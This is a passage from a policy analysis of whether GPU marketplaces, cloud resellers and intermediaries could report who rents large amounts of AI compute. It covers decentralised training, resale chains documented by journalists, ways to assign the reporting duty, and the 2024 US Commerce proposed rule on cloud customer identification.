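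A renter would find it hard to use that capacity as a single large computer. If 20,000 GPUs were spread evenly over 40 data centres, each site would have 500, and reaching the threshold takes 758 even if all of them are H100s. Some sites are surely larger than average, but other customers are using some of the GPUs at any time. Even if all 217 GPUs on Akash were H100s, they would reach less than a third of the threshold.

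Training the most capable models, known as frontier training, needs far more compute. Heim and Egan estimated that a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 48,000 H100s, at a cost of at least $350 million. Vast.ai advertises fewer than half that many GPUs of all kinds, and the cost is 70 times everything customers had spent on Akash.

Marketplaces look unimportant for the largest training runs in these comparisons, at least at their present size. They matter more at a threshold of 758 H100s. Vast.ai quotes $1.65 an hour for an H100, so 758 would cost about $30,000 a day. A well-funded start-up could afford that for a month or two, but it would have difficulty finding enough H100s close together.

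### Why training needs fast connections

To train a model on many GPUs, a developer usually gives each one a different batch of examples. Each GPU calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, should change. The GPUs then exchange and average these changes before starting the next batch. A very large model does not fit on one GPU, so it is split across several, which also have to exchange intermediate results constantly.

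For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of changes takes up 20 gigabytes. The minimum time to send it is:

time = size in bits ÷ speed of the connection in bits per second

Sending 20 gigabytes takes 160 seconds over a 1-gigabit-per-second internet connection, compared with 0.4 seconds over a 400-gigabit InfiniBand link in a data centre. A training run repeats this transfer many thousands of times, so on the slower connection the GPUs would be idle most of the time.

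Vast.ai can join rented machines into a private network only if they are in the same physical cluster, and customers who want InfiniBand have to request a cluster of A100s, H100s or H200s. Overclock Labs writes that Akash could not host training jobs that depended on InfiniBand until it added InfiniBand support. That support helps owners who have many connected servers in one building, but it doesn't help with GPUs in separate homes.

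Researchers have found ways to train over slow connections. In one method, DiLoCo, each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for many steps, often hundreds, before the groups combine their changes. This way they send far less data, but the copies diverge between exchanges and the method has to correct for that.

The start-up Prime Intellect used this approach in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on servers on three continents. At most 14 servers, each with eight H100s, took part at one time. In 2025 it produced INTELLECT-2, with 32 billion parameters, by instead improving an existing model through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the better ones more likely. Scattered machines are well suited to producing the answers because they can work separately.

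Covenant-72B, trained in 2026, has 72 billion parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware could take part in its training. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B each used roughly a trillion tokens, which gives about 6 × 10²² operations for INTELLECT-1 and 5 × 10²³ for Covenant-72B.

That is an eightfold increase in less than two years, and shows that people can train a useful language model over the internet. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would still use about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B's did. The projects also relied mainly on data-centre GPUs, so they are weak evidence that anyone could train such a model on thousands of gaming cards.

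### Inference and fine-tuning

Inference, the use of a trained model to answer requests, needs much less communication between servers than training does. If a model fits on one server, a company can run a copy on each of a hundred servers, even in different countries, and send each request to whichever is free. Vast.ai's home page describes a customer, Creatix Technology, whose apps serve 200,000 people a day from rented GPUs.

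Akash's developers have also turned towards inference. In early 2026 the project opened sign-ups for Homenode, which lets people offer their own graphics cards for inference, starting with the RTX 4090, the RTX 5090 and one workstation card. Akash's inference service, AkashML, processed 1.7 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many model hosts.

Processing 1.7 billion tokens need not take much compute. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 70 billion parameters would require 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations. Seven H100s could perform these in a day at 40 per cent utilisation. Inference often runs less efficiently than that, so a few dozen GPUs may be more realistic.

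Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, lies between the two. Developers can fine-tune a model by adjusting a small share of its parameters, often on a single server.

A single server can also run a very large model. Vast.ai offers a ready-made set-up for running Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on eight Nvidia B300 chips. Training the model required a large cluster, but someone who downloads it can run it on a rental too small to meet a threshold of 758 H100s.

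### Who could file the report

Vast.ai is the obvious choice to report who uses the machines rented on its marketplace. It knows which account rented which machine, for how long and at what price, and it has records on both the owner and the renter. It can't be sure of the renter's real name, but it already runs identity checks on owners and could extend them to large renters.

A payment processor has better information about the payer. Stripe could identify a cardholder who paid Vast.ai $50,000, but it would not know whether the money bought H100s, gaming cards or storage. If the cardholder then passed the credit to another user, Stripe's record would identify the cardholder instead of that user. Its data would be more useful for checking a name the platform reported.

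Individual owners are poorly placed to report who uses their GPUs. They can see a network address and how busy the machine is, but they cannot check who the renter is. A renter with 800 GPUs might be renting from dozens of owners in different countries. Overclock Labs is adding confidential computing to Akash, which would prevent owners from inspecting the renter's work. Owners with a whole data centre are an exception, since they could at least confirm how many of their machines the marketplace had rented out.

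Identifying renters would be harder on Akash than on Vast.ai. The Console's operator could report customers who pay by card, much as Vast.ai could, and could ask for identity documents before a large rental. But a user with a crypto wallet could reach the network through other software. Overclock Labs, which writes code for Akash, does not have a contract with every renter, and a duty to identify them all would require changes that token holders might vote down.

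The public ledger makes up for some of this. Officials can see which wallet rented from which provider and what it paid, without anyone filing a report. They would still have to connect wallets to people, and one person can create any number of wallets. A state could instead require large providers on the network to refuse big rentals from wallets whose owners have not identified themselves, though this would work only for providers within its jurisdiction.

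### The case for exempting small rentals

Most marketplace customers rent far too little compute to train a frontier model. Vast.ai says its marketplace serves more than 120,000 developers, researchers and companies and handles more than 700,000 transactions a month. A $5 deposit buys about three hours on an H100, so an identity check could easily cost more than the rental. If marketplaces reported every customer, the few reports that mattered would be hard to find among hundreds of thousands about students and hobbyists. Collecting all their names would also intrude on people's privacy for little gain.

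A large user can exploit an exemption for small renters by splitting its rentals across accounts. If a state exempts anyone who rents up to 64 GPUs at a time, a company could open 12 accounts, rent 64 H100s through each, and control 768 without appearing in any report. It could register each account with a free email address, pay with different payment cards or cryptocurrency, and spread the accounts over several marketplaces.

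Splitting the rental hardly hinders inference, because the machines do not need to communicate. A large training run would need either a fast network between the machines, which is difficult to arrange through 12 unrelated accounts, or slower methods that have so far produced much smaller models. The exemption is therefore safer in a scheme to find large training runs than in one that also covers inference.

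A platform that exempts small renters from the identity check could reduce the risk by still keeping their records. Vast.ai already stores the data needed to detect when several accounts share a payment card, received credit from the same user or started identical jobs at the same moment. It could then ask for identification when the linked accounts together passed the limit. A careful user would avoid such links, so the method would catch accidental or clumsy splitting more often than determined evasion.

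Dedicated clusters need no such exemption. A customer who wants many machines on a fast network has to ask Vast.ai for them, so the company can require the customer's legal name and the names of its owners before providing the machines. These clusters are also the most useful rentals for training a large model.

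## What investigations of real resale chains have found

Journalists have uncovered most of the known cases in which AI compute reached its user through other companies. They worked from tender notices, loan filings, trade records and leaked contracts, usually to find out whether Chinese organisations had got round US export controls. A state that collects tenancy reports has the narrower question of whether the company renting out the chips would have named the right user.

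Press coverage tends to mix up three activities. Smugglers move chips into China in breach of US law. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad in their own names, which US rules permitted for years. In other cases, the user rents through another company, and the provider's customer list shows only that company. Requiring providers to name their direct customers fails to identify the user only in this third case. Smuggled chips are no longer in a foreign provider's data centre, if they ever were, and a user who rents in its own name would be reported correctly.

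### Chips smuggled into China

In November 2026, Bloomberg found from loan documents that Shanghai Shuoyao, a Chinese company, had borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from a local bank and offered an Nvidia GB300 rack as collateral, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The rack holds 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which require a US licence to ship to China. Bloomberg entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built it. Gigabyte declined to name the original buyer, so the route into China is unknown.

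Shuoyao also provides services to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. But Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted these servers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data center linked to Alice Huang*.

Other smuggling cases began with purchases in the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* describes the indictment of a California businessman whose company bought 100 H100 servers for more than $22 million. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore, and he has pleaded not guilty. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. Some were shell companies or commercial intermediaries that helped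 the buyers obtain chips, not rent computing time.

Tenancy reports from cloud providers outside China would have revealed none of these chips. Inspectors would have to notice that chips were missing from where the buyer had said they would be.

### Leases in the user's own name

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has rented H100 servers in Malaysia from a cloud company called Aolani since February 2025. It later arranged to use a much larger cluster there, with 36,000 Blackwell chips worth around $2.5 billion. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* takes these figures from the Wall Street Journal. Aolani would own and operate the machines, but its existing hardware was worth about $100 million, and it was unclear who was paying for the additional hardware.

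Nvidia considered the arrangement legal. ByteDance was not on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, made a smaller deal of the same kind. It gained access to 2,300 Blackwell chips that a company in Jakarta operated, and lawyers considered this legal too, according to Tom's Hardware. At roughly 36,000 TPP per chip, the cluster has about seven times the computing power of the Remote Access Rule's threshold.

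Larger companies have done the same. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 GPUs in South-East Asia, and ByteDance and Alibaba are pursuing similar long leases. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, which draws on the Financial Times, also reports that Nvidia has told its cloud partners to limit such deals.

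Direct-customer reporting would have worked in all these cases. Aolani knew it was renting to ByteDance and would have named ByteDance in its report. The Journal had to rely on people familiar with the arrangements because no rule required Aolani to tell a government who its customer was.

### Moonshot's several deals

Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, appears in at least three accounts of access to Blackwell chips. They may describe different activities.

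In the first case, the White House claimed in July 2026 that Moonshot had obtained remote access to Blackwell chips through a facility in Thailand. UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought Nvidia Blackwell access in Europe*, which retells a CNBC report, does not name the facility's operator. Without a name or a contract, nobody outside the US government can tell whether Moonshot was the operator's customer or got access through a reseller. CNBC's sources said Moonshot also discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe.

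An Indonesian deal is easier to classify because it was a direct lease, in which the provider would have listed Moonshot as its customer. Moonshot signed a $150 million contract with a South-East Asian neocloud for a cluster of B300 chips, then withdrew after the United States restricted remote access. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) attributes this to The Information, which cited two people with direct knowledge. Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price in advance, when 15 per cent was typical.

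Bloomberg then found documents filed with regulators in Beijing about contracts from August 2026. Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, valued at 432 million yuan, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. The documents name a company called Lingmeixin as the lessor. Moonshot has denied the account.

The contract price for those servers comes to 13.5 million yuan each, or about $2 million. The Financial Times found that B300 equipment selling for about $600,000 internationally had recently fetched $2.8 million in China. A contract price so far above the international one would fit servers that smugglers had already brought into China, although a rental price may also include several years of power and maintenance. If the servers are in China, a foreign cloud provider's tenancy report could not include them. If they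 are abroad, a report from the lessor would name Moonshot, but a report from the lessor's supplier might not.

### Shenzhen University and Amazon's cloud

In August 2024 Reuters published a study of about 50 tender documents that Chinese organisations had posted in public databases over the previous year. Eleven of the organisations had sought access to restricted US technology or cloud services, according to Data Center Dynamics. Many of them planned to buy through intermediaries (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Four named AWS as the provider and accessed it through Chinese companies, according to Verdict.

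Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan ($27,996) on an AWS account that gave it access to servers with A100 and H100 chips, which it bought through Yunda Technology, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The tender did not specify the project. Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College, a vocational college, spent 85,000 yuan on access to advanced chips through AWS, according to another Reuters report in ThePrint.

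Some of the 11, such as the research institute Zhejiang Lab and a national centre for chip-design software, had instead used or shown interest in AI models available through AWS. A customer who sends questions to a hosted model doesn't rent any chips, so a tenancy report would list whoever runs the model.

The purchases broke no US rule, and Amazon told Reuters that AWS complied with all applicable US laws, according to OODA Loop. This does not establish whether AWS knew who was using the account. AWS would have had the university's name if Yunda took part in its partner programme and filled in the forms honestly, but may have had only Yunda's name if Yunda opened an account as an ordinary customer.

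The amount of compute was small. At $2.50 an hour for each H100, $27,996 would rent one eight-GPU server for about eight weeks. A reporting threshold of 758 H100s would exclude the university even if Yunda had never been involved. Officials would have learned the university's name only if a reporting scheme covered small rentals and required Yunda to identify its customer.

Reuters's evidence was a purchase notice that the university, as a public body, had published. A private company that bought the same service through Yunda would have had no tender to publish.

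### Tencent's use of Datasection's chips

Datasection, a Tokyo company that moved from marketing services into AI data centres, is the clearest example of an intermediary serving a large, unnamed customer. In July 2025 it signed a $406 million contract with a customer it described only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. It agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 B200 chips to be used at a site in Osaka. The Financial Times' sources identified the customer as Tencent, according to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*.

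A second deal, worth $800 million, was for a site in Sydney with tens of thousands of B300 chips. The sources said Tencent would be the main user there as well, and that a Tokyo company called NowNaw acted as an intermediary for data protection.

Datasection has not confirmed any of this. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* says that Barron's also reported Tencent was a client, and that Datasection's chief executive told Barron's "I don't say yes; I don't say no" when asked about it. Everyone involved says they obeyed the law, and Datasection says that Nvidia and the US Commerce Department approved its use of the chips. Renting the chips directly to Tencent would have been legal at the time, so Tencent did not need an intermediary to get round a ban.

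Public accounts do not establish whether NowNaw or Tencent signed the contract with Datasection. If NowNaw signed it, a report of direct customers would list NowNaw, and officials would have attributed the chips to a little-known company in Tokyo. The 5,000 chips in Osaka alone come to about 180 million TPP, 15 times the Remote Access Rule's threshold. If Tencent signed it and NowNaw only handles data, the same report would correctly list Tencent.

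Datasection probably knew who the user was in either case. It had the right to end the agreements if the United States changed its rules on China, a clause it would hardly have negotiated for a purely Japanese customer. If Datasection had filled in a form with fields for both the user and the contracting party, it could therefore have named Tencent without anyone questioning NowNaw.

### Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary

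Megaspeed is the largest documented case. It began in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, created a unit in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. A New York Times investigation, which Shilov retells in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, brought the case to wide attention. Since 2024, US authorities have been examining whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which the company denies.

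In December 2026 Reuters reported on internal Megaspeed records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The approvals total $13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). This figure overstates Megaspeed's business because it combines deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, and Reuters could not establish which deals the parties carried out.

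Most of the servers came from Aivres Systems, a California manufacturer formerly called Inspur. It changed its name after the United States blacklisted companies in the Chinese Inspur group in 2023. A New York Times analysis of trade records, cited by CBS News, found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. About $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips. The buyers were Megaspeed and Aolani, which rents to ByteDance.

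Accounts of who owns Aivres conflict. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* reports that court filings describe it as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, part of the Inspur group. A commentator in Asia Times says it is no longer a subsidiary. Aivres itself is not on the Entity List. Its ownership matters for export control, but a tenancy report would not mention it because in these transactions it sold servers rather than renting out compute.

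Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix bought the machines, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, rented computing capacity. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the main contracts. One, which runs until March 2028, includes a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules.

Some quantities on the Apex and Speedmatrix sides match. Apex had an agreement for 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers from Aivres. Another agreement among the Apex entries adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 modules. Dividing the capacity by 249 gives exactly 180 petaflops, which is about what a GB300 rack performs at 16-bit precision.

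These matches don't prove that Speedmatrix bought the machines for Apex, but coincidence seems unlikely. At 16-bit precision, 44,820 petaflops is about 717 million TPP, or 60 times the Remote Access Rule's threshold. An official with both the purchase orders and the rental contracts could have connected them without help from Megaspeed.

The name in a tenancy report would have depended on who filed it. One record describes an $897 million agreement for 96 megawatts in a data centre of the Malaysian company YTL, which would have reported Megaspeed or one of Megaspeed's subsidiaries as its tenant. The records also include about $300 million of cloud-service agreements between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian companies. Under those agreements, the supplier would have reported another company in its own group as the customer.

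The company that signed with Apex would have named Apex in its report. Officials would then have needed to find out who owned Apex, which corporate records showed. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* traced Apex through a Cayman Islands holding company to Alibaba Group. The newspaper also found that Speedmatrix had pledged equipment to Apex as security in June 2024, more than two years before the United States blacklisted both companies.

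Nobody has shown publicly who used the machines after that. Alibaba may have used them for its own models, but it also sells cloud services, so Apex could have been one more link in a longer chain. The records that Reuters saw do not identify the end users, and they do not show that Chinese companies used the machines remotely or that hardware reached China. The evidence for a lease to an Alibaba subsidiary is therefore stronger than the evidence for smuggling or hidden resale.

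The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Apex had paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. A person familiar with the payments said such arrangements were common between data-centre companies and their customers.

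Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A reliable census could show whether the chips are where Megaspeed says they are, but the lawyers would also need to examine the rental contracts and access records to find out who has been logging in to them.

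US authorities say that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. In July, Speedmatrix placed its $804 million order with Aivres for the 249 GB300 modules. Reuters could not confirm that Aivres delivered them. If it did, a server maker supplied a buyer that the chip designer had refused, much as a reseller can supply a user that a cloud provider would turn away.

### RiCloud AI and a whisky importer

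RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose, California, became an official Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen. CBS News found that RiCloud had agreed to lease 300 B300 servers for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a company in Taiwan known mainly for selling whisky. Agencia had earned $609,000 in 2025 and was moving into AI data centres.

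The deal may never go ahead. UKNIP's *Nvidia chip sales to Chinese-owned firms under scrutiny* reports that a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission described it as a non-binding letter of intent, with a deposit that might be refundable. No authority has accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

If the lease goes ahead, RiCloud would report Agencia as its customer, and an official would have good reason to ask who needs 2,400 GPUs. Agencia, a whisky importer new to the business, may well intend to rent them out. Its customers would then be the users, but nobody has published their names or shown that Agencia has any customers.

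CBS News also reports that Yuxing's chairman became chairman of Agencia before it made its data-centre commitments. A form that asks for shareholders and parent companies but not directors might miss this link. Shared directors are common and do not show that RiCloud is dealing with itself, but officials could reasonably ask for more information about a large lease between related companies.

### What different reports would have named

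The table compares three forms of report for these cases. It assumes that the cloud provider files the first report, that everyone answers truthfully and that there is no minimum rental size.

| Rental | Direct customer only | Direct customer and its owners | Every intermediary also names its customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS servers for Shenzhen University | Yunda or the university, depending on the account | Yunda's owners as well, if Yunda held the account | Shenzhen University |
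| Aolani's cluster | ByteDance | ByteDance | ByteDance |
| Megaspeed's capacity for Apex | Apex | Apex and Alibaba | Apex's customers as well, if it has any |
| Datasection's chips | NowNaw, if it signed the contract | NowNaw and its owners | Tencent |
| RiCloud's proposed lease | Agencia | Agencia and its shareholders | Agencia's customers, if it rents out the servers |

Ownership information would have helped most in the Megaspeed case, because Alibaba owns Apex. It would have helped little in Shenzhen University's case, because a university doesn't have to own the company it buys from. The same may be true of Tencent and NowNaw.

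### How far the cases can be generalised

All these cases come from investigations that succeeded, and their methods were better at finding some kinds of user than others. Reuters could find Shenzhen University because public bodies publish tenders. Bloomberg could find the rack in Shanghai because its owner had used it to secure a loan. Trade records show shipments of servers but not a reseller giving customers logins. A GPU sub-lease between two private companies that pay from their own funds and keep the contract to themselves would leave none of this evidence.

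The cases concentrate on China for a similar reason. US export controls gave journalists, prosecutors and members of Congress a reason to look for Chinese users. Few people would investigate an American start-up that sub-leased spare GPUs to another American start-up, though its cloud provider's report of who used them would be just as wrong. So the cases cannot show whether Chinese companies rent through intermediaries more often than others do.

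The articles also outnumber the independent findings. CBS News, IBTimes UK and Eastern Mirror all describe Aivres's exports, but they rely on the same New York Times analysis of trade records. The accounts of Tencent's arrangement have somewhat broader support, since the Financial Times and Barron's each cited their own sources, though those sources are anonymous.

None of these investigations measures what share of rented compute passes through intermediaries. Reuters found its 11 organisations by searching for restricted technology, so they are not a representative sample of cloud customers. Megaspeed's $13.3 billion can't be used as the numerator, because the records include some money more than once and part of the capacity may never have existed. Estimating the share would require a random sample of rentals and access to the contracts behind them, which a government, unlike a newspaper,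 could demand.

Most of the rentals also date from before the Remote Access Rule, when ByteDance had little legal reason to keep its name out of Aolani's records. The rule gives companies that expect to be refused a licence a new reason to use an intermediary, but it may also lead some to give up, as Moonshot did in Indonesia. The older cases are therefore a poor guide to how often users will hide behind other companies.

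## Which party in the chain should report

In the Shenzhen University case, Yunda knew who the user was even if AWS did not. To learn the university's name, a government could have required Yunda to report it, AWS to collect it from Yunda, or the university to declare its own rental. These options give the work to different parties, and they fail in different ways when one party withholds the information.

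### Five ways to assign the duty

In the invented chain, company X rents 800 H100s at cloud A's site. It rents 300 from A, 300 from reseller C and 200 from marketplace D. C and D both rent from reseller B. The table shows how many of X's GPUs a state could find under each arrangement. A counts as both the data-centre operator and the first provider.

| Who reports | X's GPUs if everyone reports honestly | X's GPUs if C stays silent | Who does the work |
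|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operator, on its direct customers only | 300 | 300 | A |
| Every company, on its own customers | 800 | 500, and C's 700 GPUs have no named user | A, B, C and D |
| First provider, for the whole chain | 800 | 500, until A has C cut off | Mostly A and B |
| Last seller before the end user | 800 | 500, with no sign that any are missing | A, C and D |
| End user | 800 | 800 | X |

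Reports on direct customers take the least work because A already has the names on its invoices. But A would list B as its largest customer, and officials would learn of only three-eighths of X's GPUs. They would learn even less if A rented space in another company's building and the building's owner had to report instead, because the owner would name only A. If the site is abroad, the state depends on the host state to share the report.

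If every company reports its own customers, no company has to question another's customers. But the state has to match the entries for X in three reports and supervise many small resellers, some of which would need to set up identity checks for the first time. If C doesn't report, B's report still shows that C has 700 GPUs, so officials know which company to ask. If C is abroad, they may have no power to make it answer, but they can still see how many GPUs are unaccounted for.

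A state could instead make A responsible for reporting on the whole chain. C and D would report X to B, B would pass the reports to A, and A would file them. A can put pressure on a reseller that doesn't report, in any country, because it can tell B to cut C off and can disconnect B's machines if B refuses. But if A is abroad or files carelessly, the state may lose the information about everyone below A in the chain.

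If only the last seller had to report, B would not have to report the GPUs it resells, but each seller would have to know whether it is the last. C would have to ask X whether it rents the GPUs to anyone else, and rely on the answer. A would have to find out that B uses 124 of the GPUs itself and resells the other 900. If C does not report or is abroad, its GPUs appear in no report, because B never had to mention C.

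X is the only company that knows about all three of its contracts, and it also knows what it uses the chips for. BSA (2024), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, argued that any duty to report AI training should fall directly on the customer, partly because providers often don't have the information. A declaration by X would put no burden on the resellers and reveal none of their customers to a competitor. But if X wants to hide, or is abroad and ignores the rule, nobody else's report would reveal it. Self-declaration is therefore more useful as a check on the sellers' reports than as a replacement for them.

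### The 2024 proposed rule

The US Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal is the most detailed attempt to put one of these arrangements into law. It would make the first provider responsible for the resellers below it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) traces the proposal to two executive orders. President Trump issued Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could identify them. It told Commerce to propose rules requiring providers to verify their foreign customers. President Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110, added the duties on foreign resellers and a requirement to report foreigners who train large AI models. Both orders drew on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president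 regulate foreign economic dealings during a declared national emergency.

The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning computing capacity, such as virtual machines and bare-metal servers, on which customers can run software they choose. It set no minimum size, so it applied to both small web servers and GPU clusters. American resellers counted as providers and had the same duties, but foreign subsidiaries of American providers did not.

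Under section 7.302 of the text, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* reproduces, each provider needed a written customer identification programme. This is a set of procedures for establishing who a customer is. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider had to collect:

- its name and address, and the places from which it would use the service
- its email address, phone number and means of payment
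- for a company, its beneficial owners, defined as people who hold at least 25 per cent of it or have substantial control over it

The provider then had to verify the customer's identity, log the IP addresses the customer used to manage its account, and keep the records for two years after the account closed.

Most of these records would have stayed with the provider. Commerce would have received a yearly form describing the provider's procedures, stating its number of customers and listing its foreign resellers. Investigators would have had to request a particular customer's name. The proposal therefore mostly required providers to keep records rather than report who their tenants were.

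### The provider's duty to control its resellers

Commerce defined a foreign reseller as a foreign person that opens an account to provide the service "subsequently, in whole or in part, to a third party". Because of the words "in part", the definition covers a company that uses most of its GPUs itself and rents out the rest.

Section 7.303 made the American provider responsible for these resellers. The provider had to ensure that each reseller kept and followed an identification programme, and had to give Commerce a copy of the programme within ten days of a request. If the provider received evidence that a reseller had not kept or followed its programme, or had made no good-faith effort to keep hackers off the service, it had to take steps to close the reseller's account. It had to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem.

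American providers had a reason to comply, because those that kept dealing with a non-compliant reseller risked a civil fine of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Commerce could also forbid or restrict accounts for customers in an entire country if many companies there offered American services that hackers used.

A provider could get an exemption from the identification programme by running an approved programme to detect and stop abuse. The exemption did not cover the reports on AI training. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, studied how groups of providers might run such abuse programmes together, and pointed out drawbacks of customer identification in its comments on the proposal.

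The definition of a foreign reseller was less clear for companies further down the chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained it as a foreign person with an account at an American provider, while the text of the rule mentioned only "an" account. If American provider A sells compute to foreign company B, which resells it to foreign company C, B is a reseller under both wordings. C's account is with B, so C is a reseller only under the rule's text. Under the Bureau's wording, B would have to identify C, but nobody would have to identify C's customers.

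The definition also depended on why a company opened its account. A foreign start-up that reserved GPUs for its own work and sub-leased the spare ones two years later could argue that it was never a reseller, because it had not opened the account to resell.

### Accounts resold to foreign persons

The proposal was aimed at foreigners, so a provider would not have to verify a customer once it had established that the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the provider would have to verify the account if the account gained a foreign beneficial owner or if the customer resold any of it to a foreign person.

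This addresses the case of a foreign developer that rents through an American company. But the provider has to know about the resale first, and the proposed text did little to ensure that. Customers had to tell the provider when they added beneficial owners, but not when they resold compute. The text also exempted verified American accounts without mentioning the exception for resale.

A second duty would have covered some of these cases, because any American offering computing capacity counted as a provider. An American start-up that sub-leased GPUs to a foreign company would itself have had to verify that company. The original provider might never have learned of the sub-lease, and the start-up might not have realised the rule applied to it.

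### Reports on large training runs

Section 7.308 came closest to a tenancy report. A provider had 15 days to tell Commerce if it knew of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyber attacks. The report included the customer's name, address, beneficial owners, payment details and security practices, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip.

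Foreign resellers had to send the same information to the American provider within 15 days, and the provider had to pass it to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If a reseller did not comply, the provider had to ask it for written evidence that it had fixed the problem. If the reseller still did not comply, the provider had to suspend the service.

Being aware that something was highly probable counted as knowing it, and Commerce could infer knowledge if a provider had deliberately avoided the facts. Without this rule, a provider could have escaped the duty by never asking its resellers anything.

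In one of Commerce's examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in a third company's building. Commerce placed the duty to report the training run on the American company, not on the building's owner.

Commerce planned to publish the technical definition of a large model later. BSA recommended a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in Executive Order 14110, because providers can more easily measure how much compute a customer rents than judge what a model could do. BSA acknowledged that this threshold would miss powerful smaller models and include some large customers that were not training models.

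Suppose A is American and the other companies in the invented chain are foreign. A would hold verified records on X for 300 GPUs, and would send B's name and a description of its procedures to Commerce. C and D would keep records on X only if the looser definition of a reseller applied to them. Commerce would learn X's name only if one of X's three suppliers knew that X was training a large model, but each would see only its own share of the work. If X were American, none of them would have to verify or report it.

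### What the industry said

Commerce received nearly 500 comments on its proposal (Friedman, 2024, *BSA Submits Comments on Commerce's Rulemaking, Addresses Foreign Ownership*). Many of the trade associations' objections came from the proposal's breadth and would carry less weight against a duty limited to large rentals of AI compute.

Cost is the clearest example. Commerce estimated that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud providers, web hosts and similar companies, contrasted this with a survey of banks in which a review cost $500 to $4,500. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, estimated a total cost of $2.5 billion a year. American banks had spent 5.2 per cent of their revenue on know-your-customer checks, and SIIA applied that share to the industry's revenue of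 $48.6 billion.

The bank figures are a poor guide to what a cloud provider would spend on millions of small accounts. They may be more accurate for a few large customers, whose rent would easily cover the cost. At Vast.ai's price, even a $4,500 review would cost less than four hours' rent on 758 H100s.

The legal objections were more serious for an American regulator. SIIA argued that the training reports conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what customer information, including names, addresses and payment details, a provider may give the government without a court order or other legal process. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) argued that the proposal also went beyond what IEEPA authorizes. That law covers dealings with a foreign element, but a provider would have to check every customer, Americans included, to find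 out who was foreign. Congress could remove both obstacles through new legislation, but Commerce could not remove them by itself.

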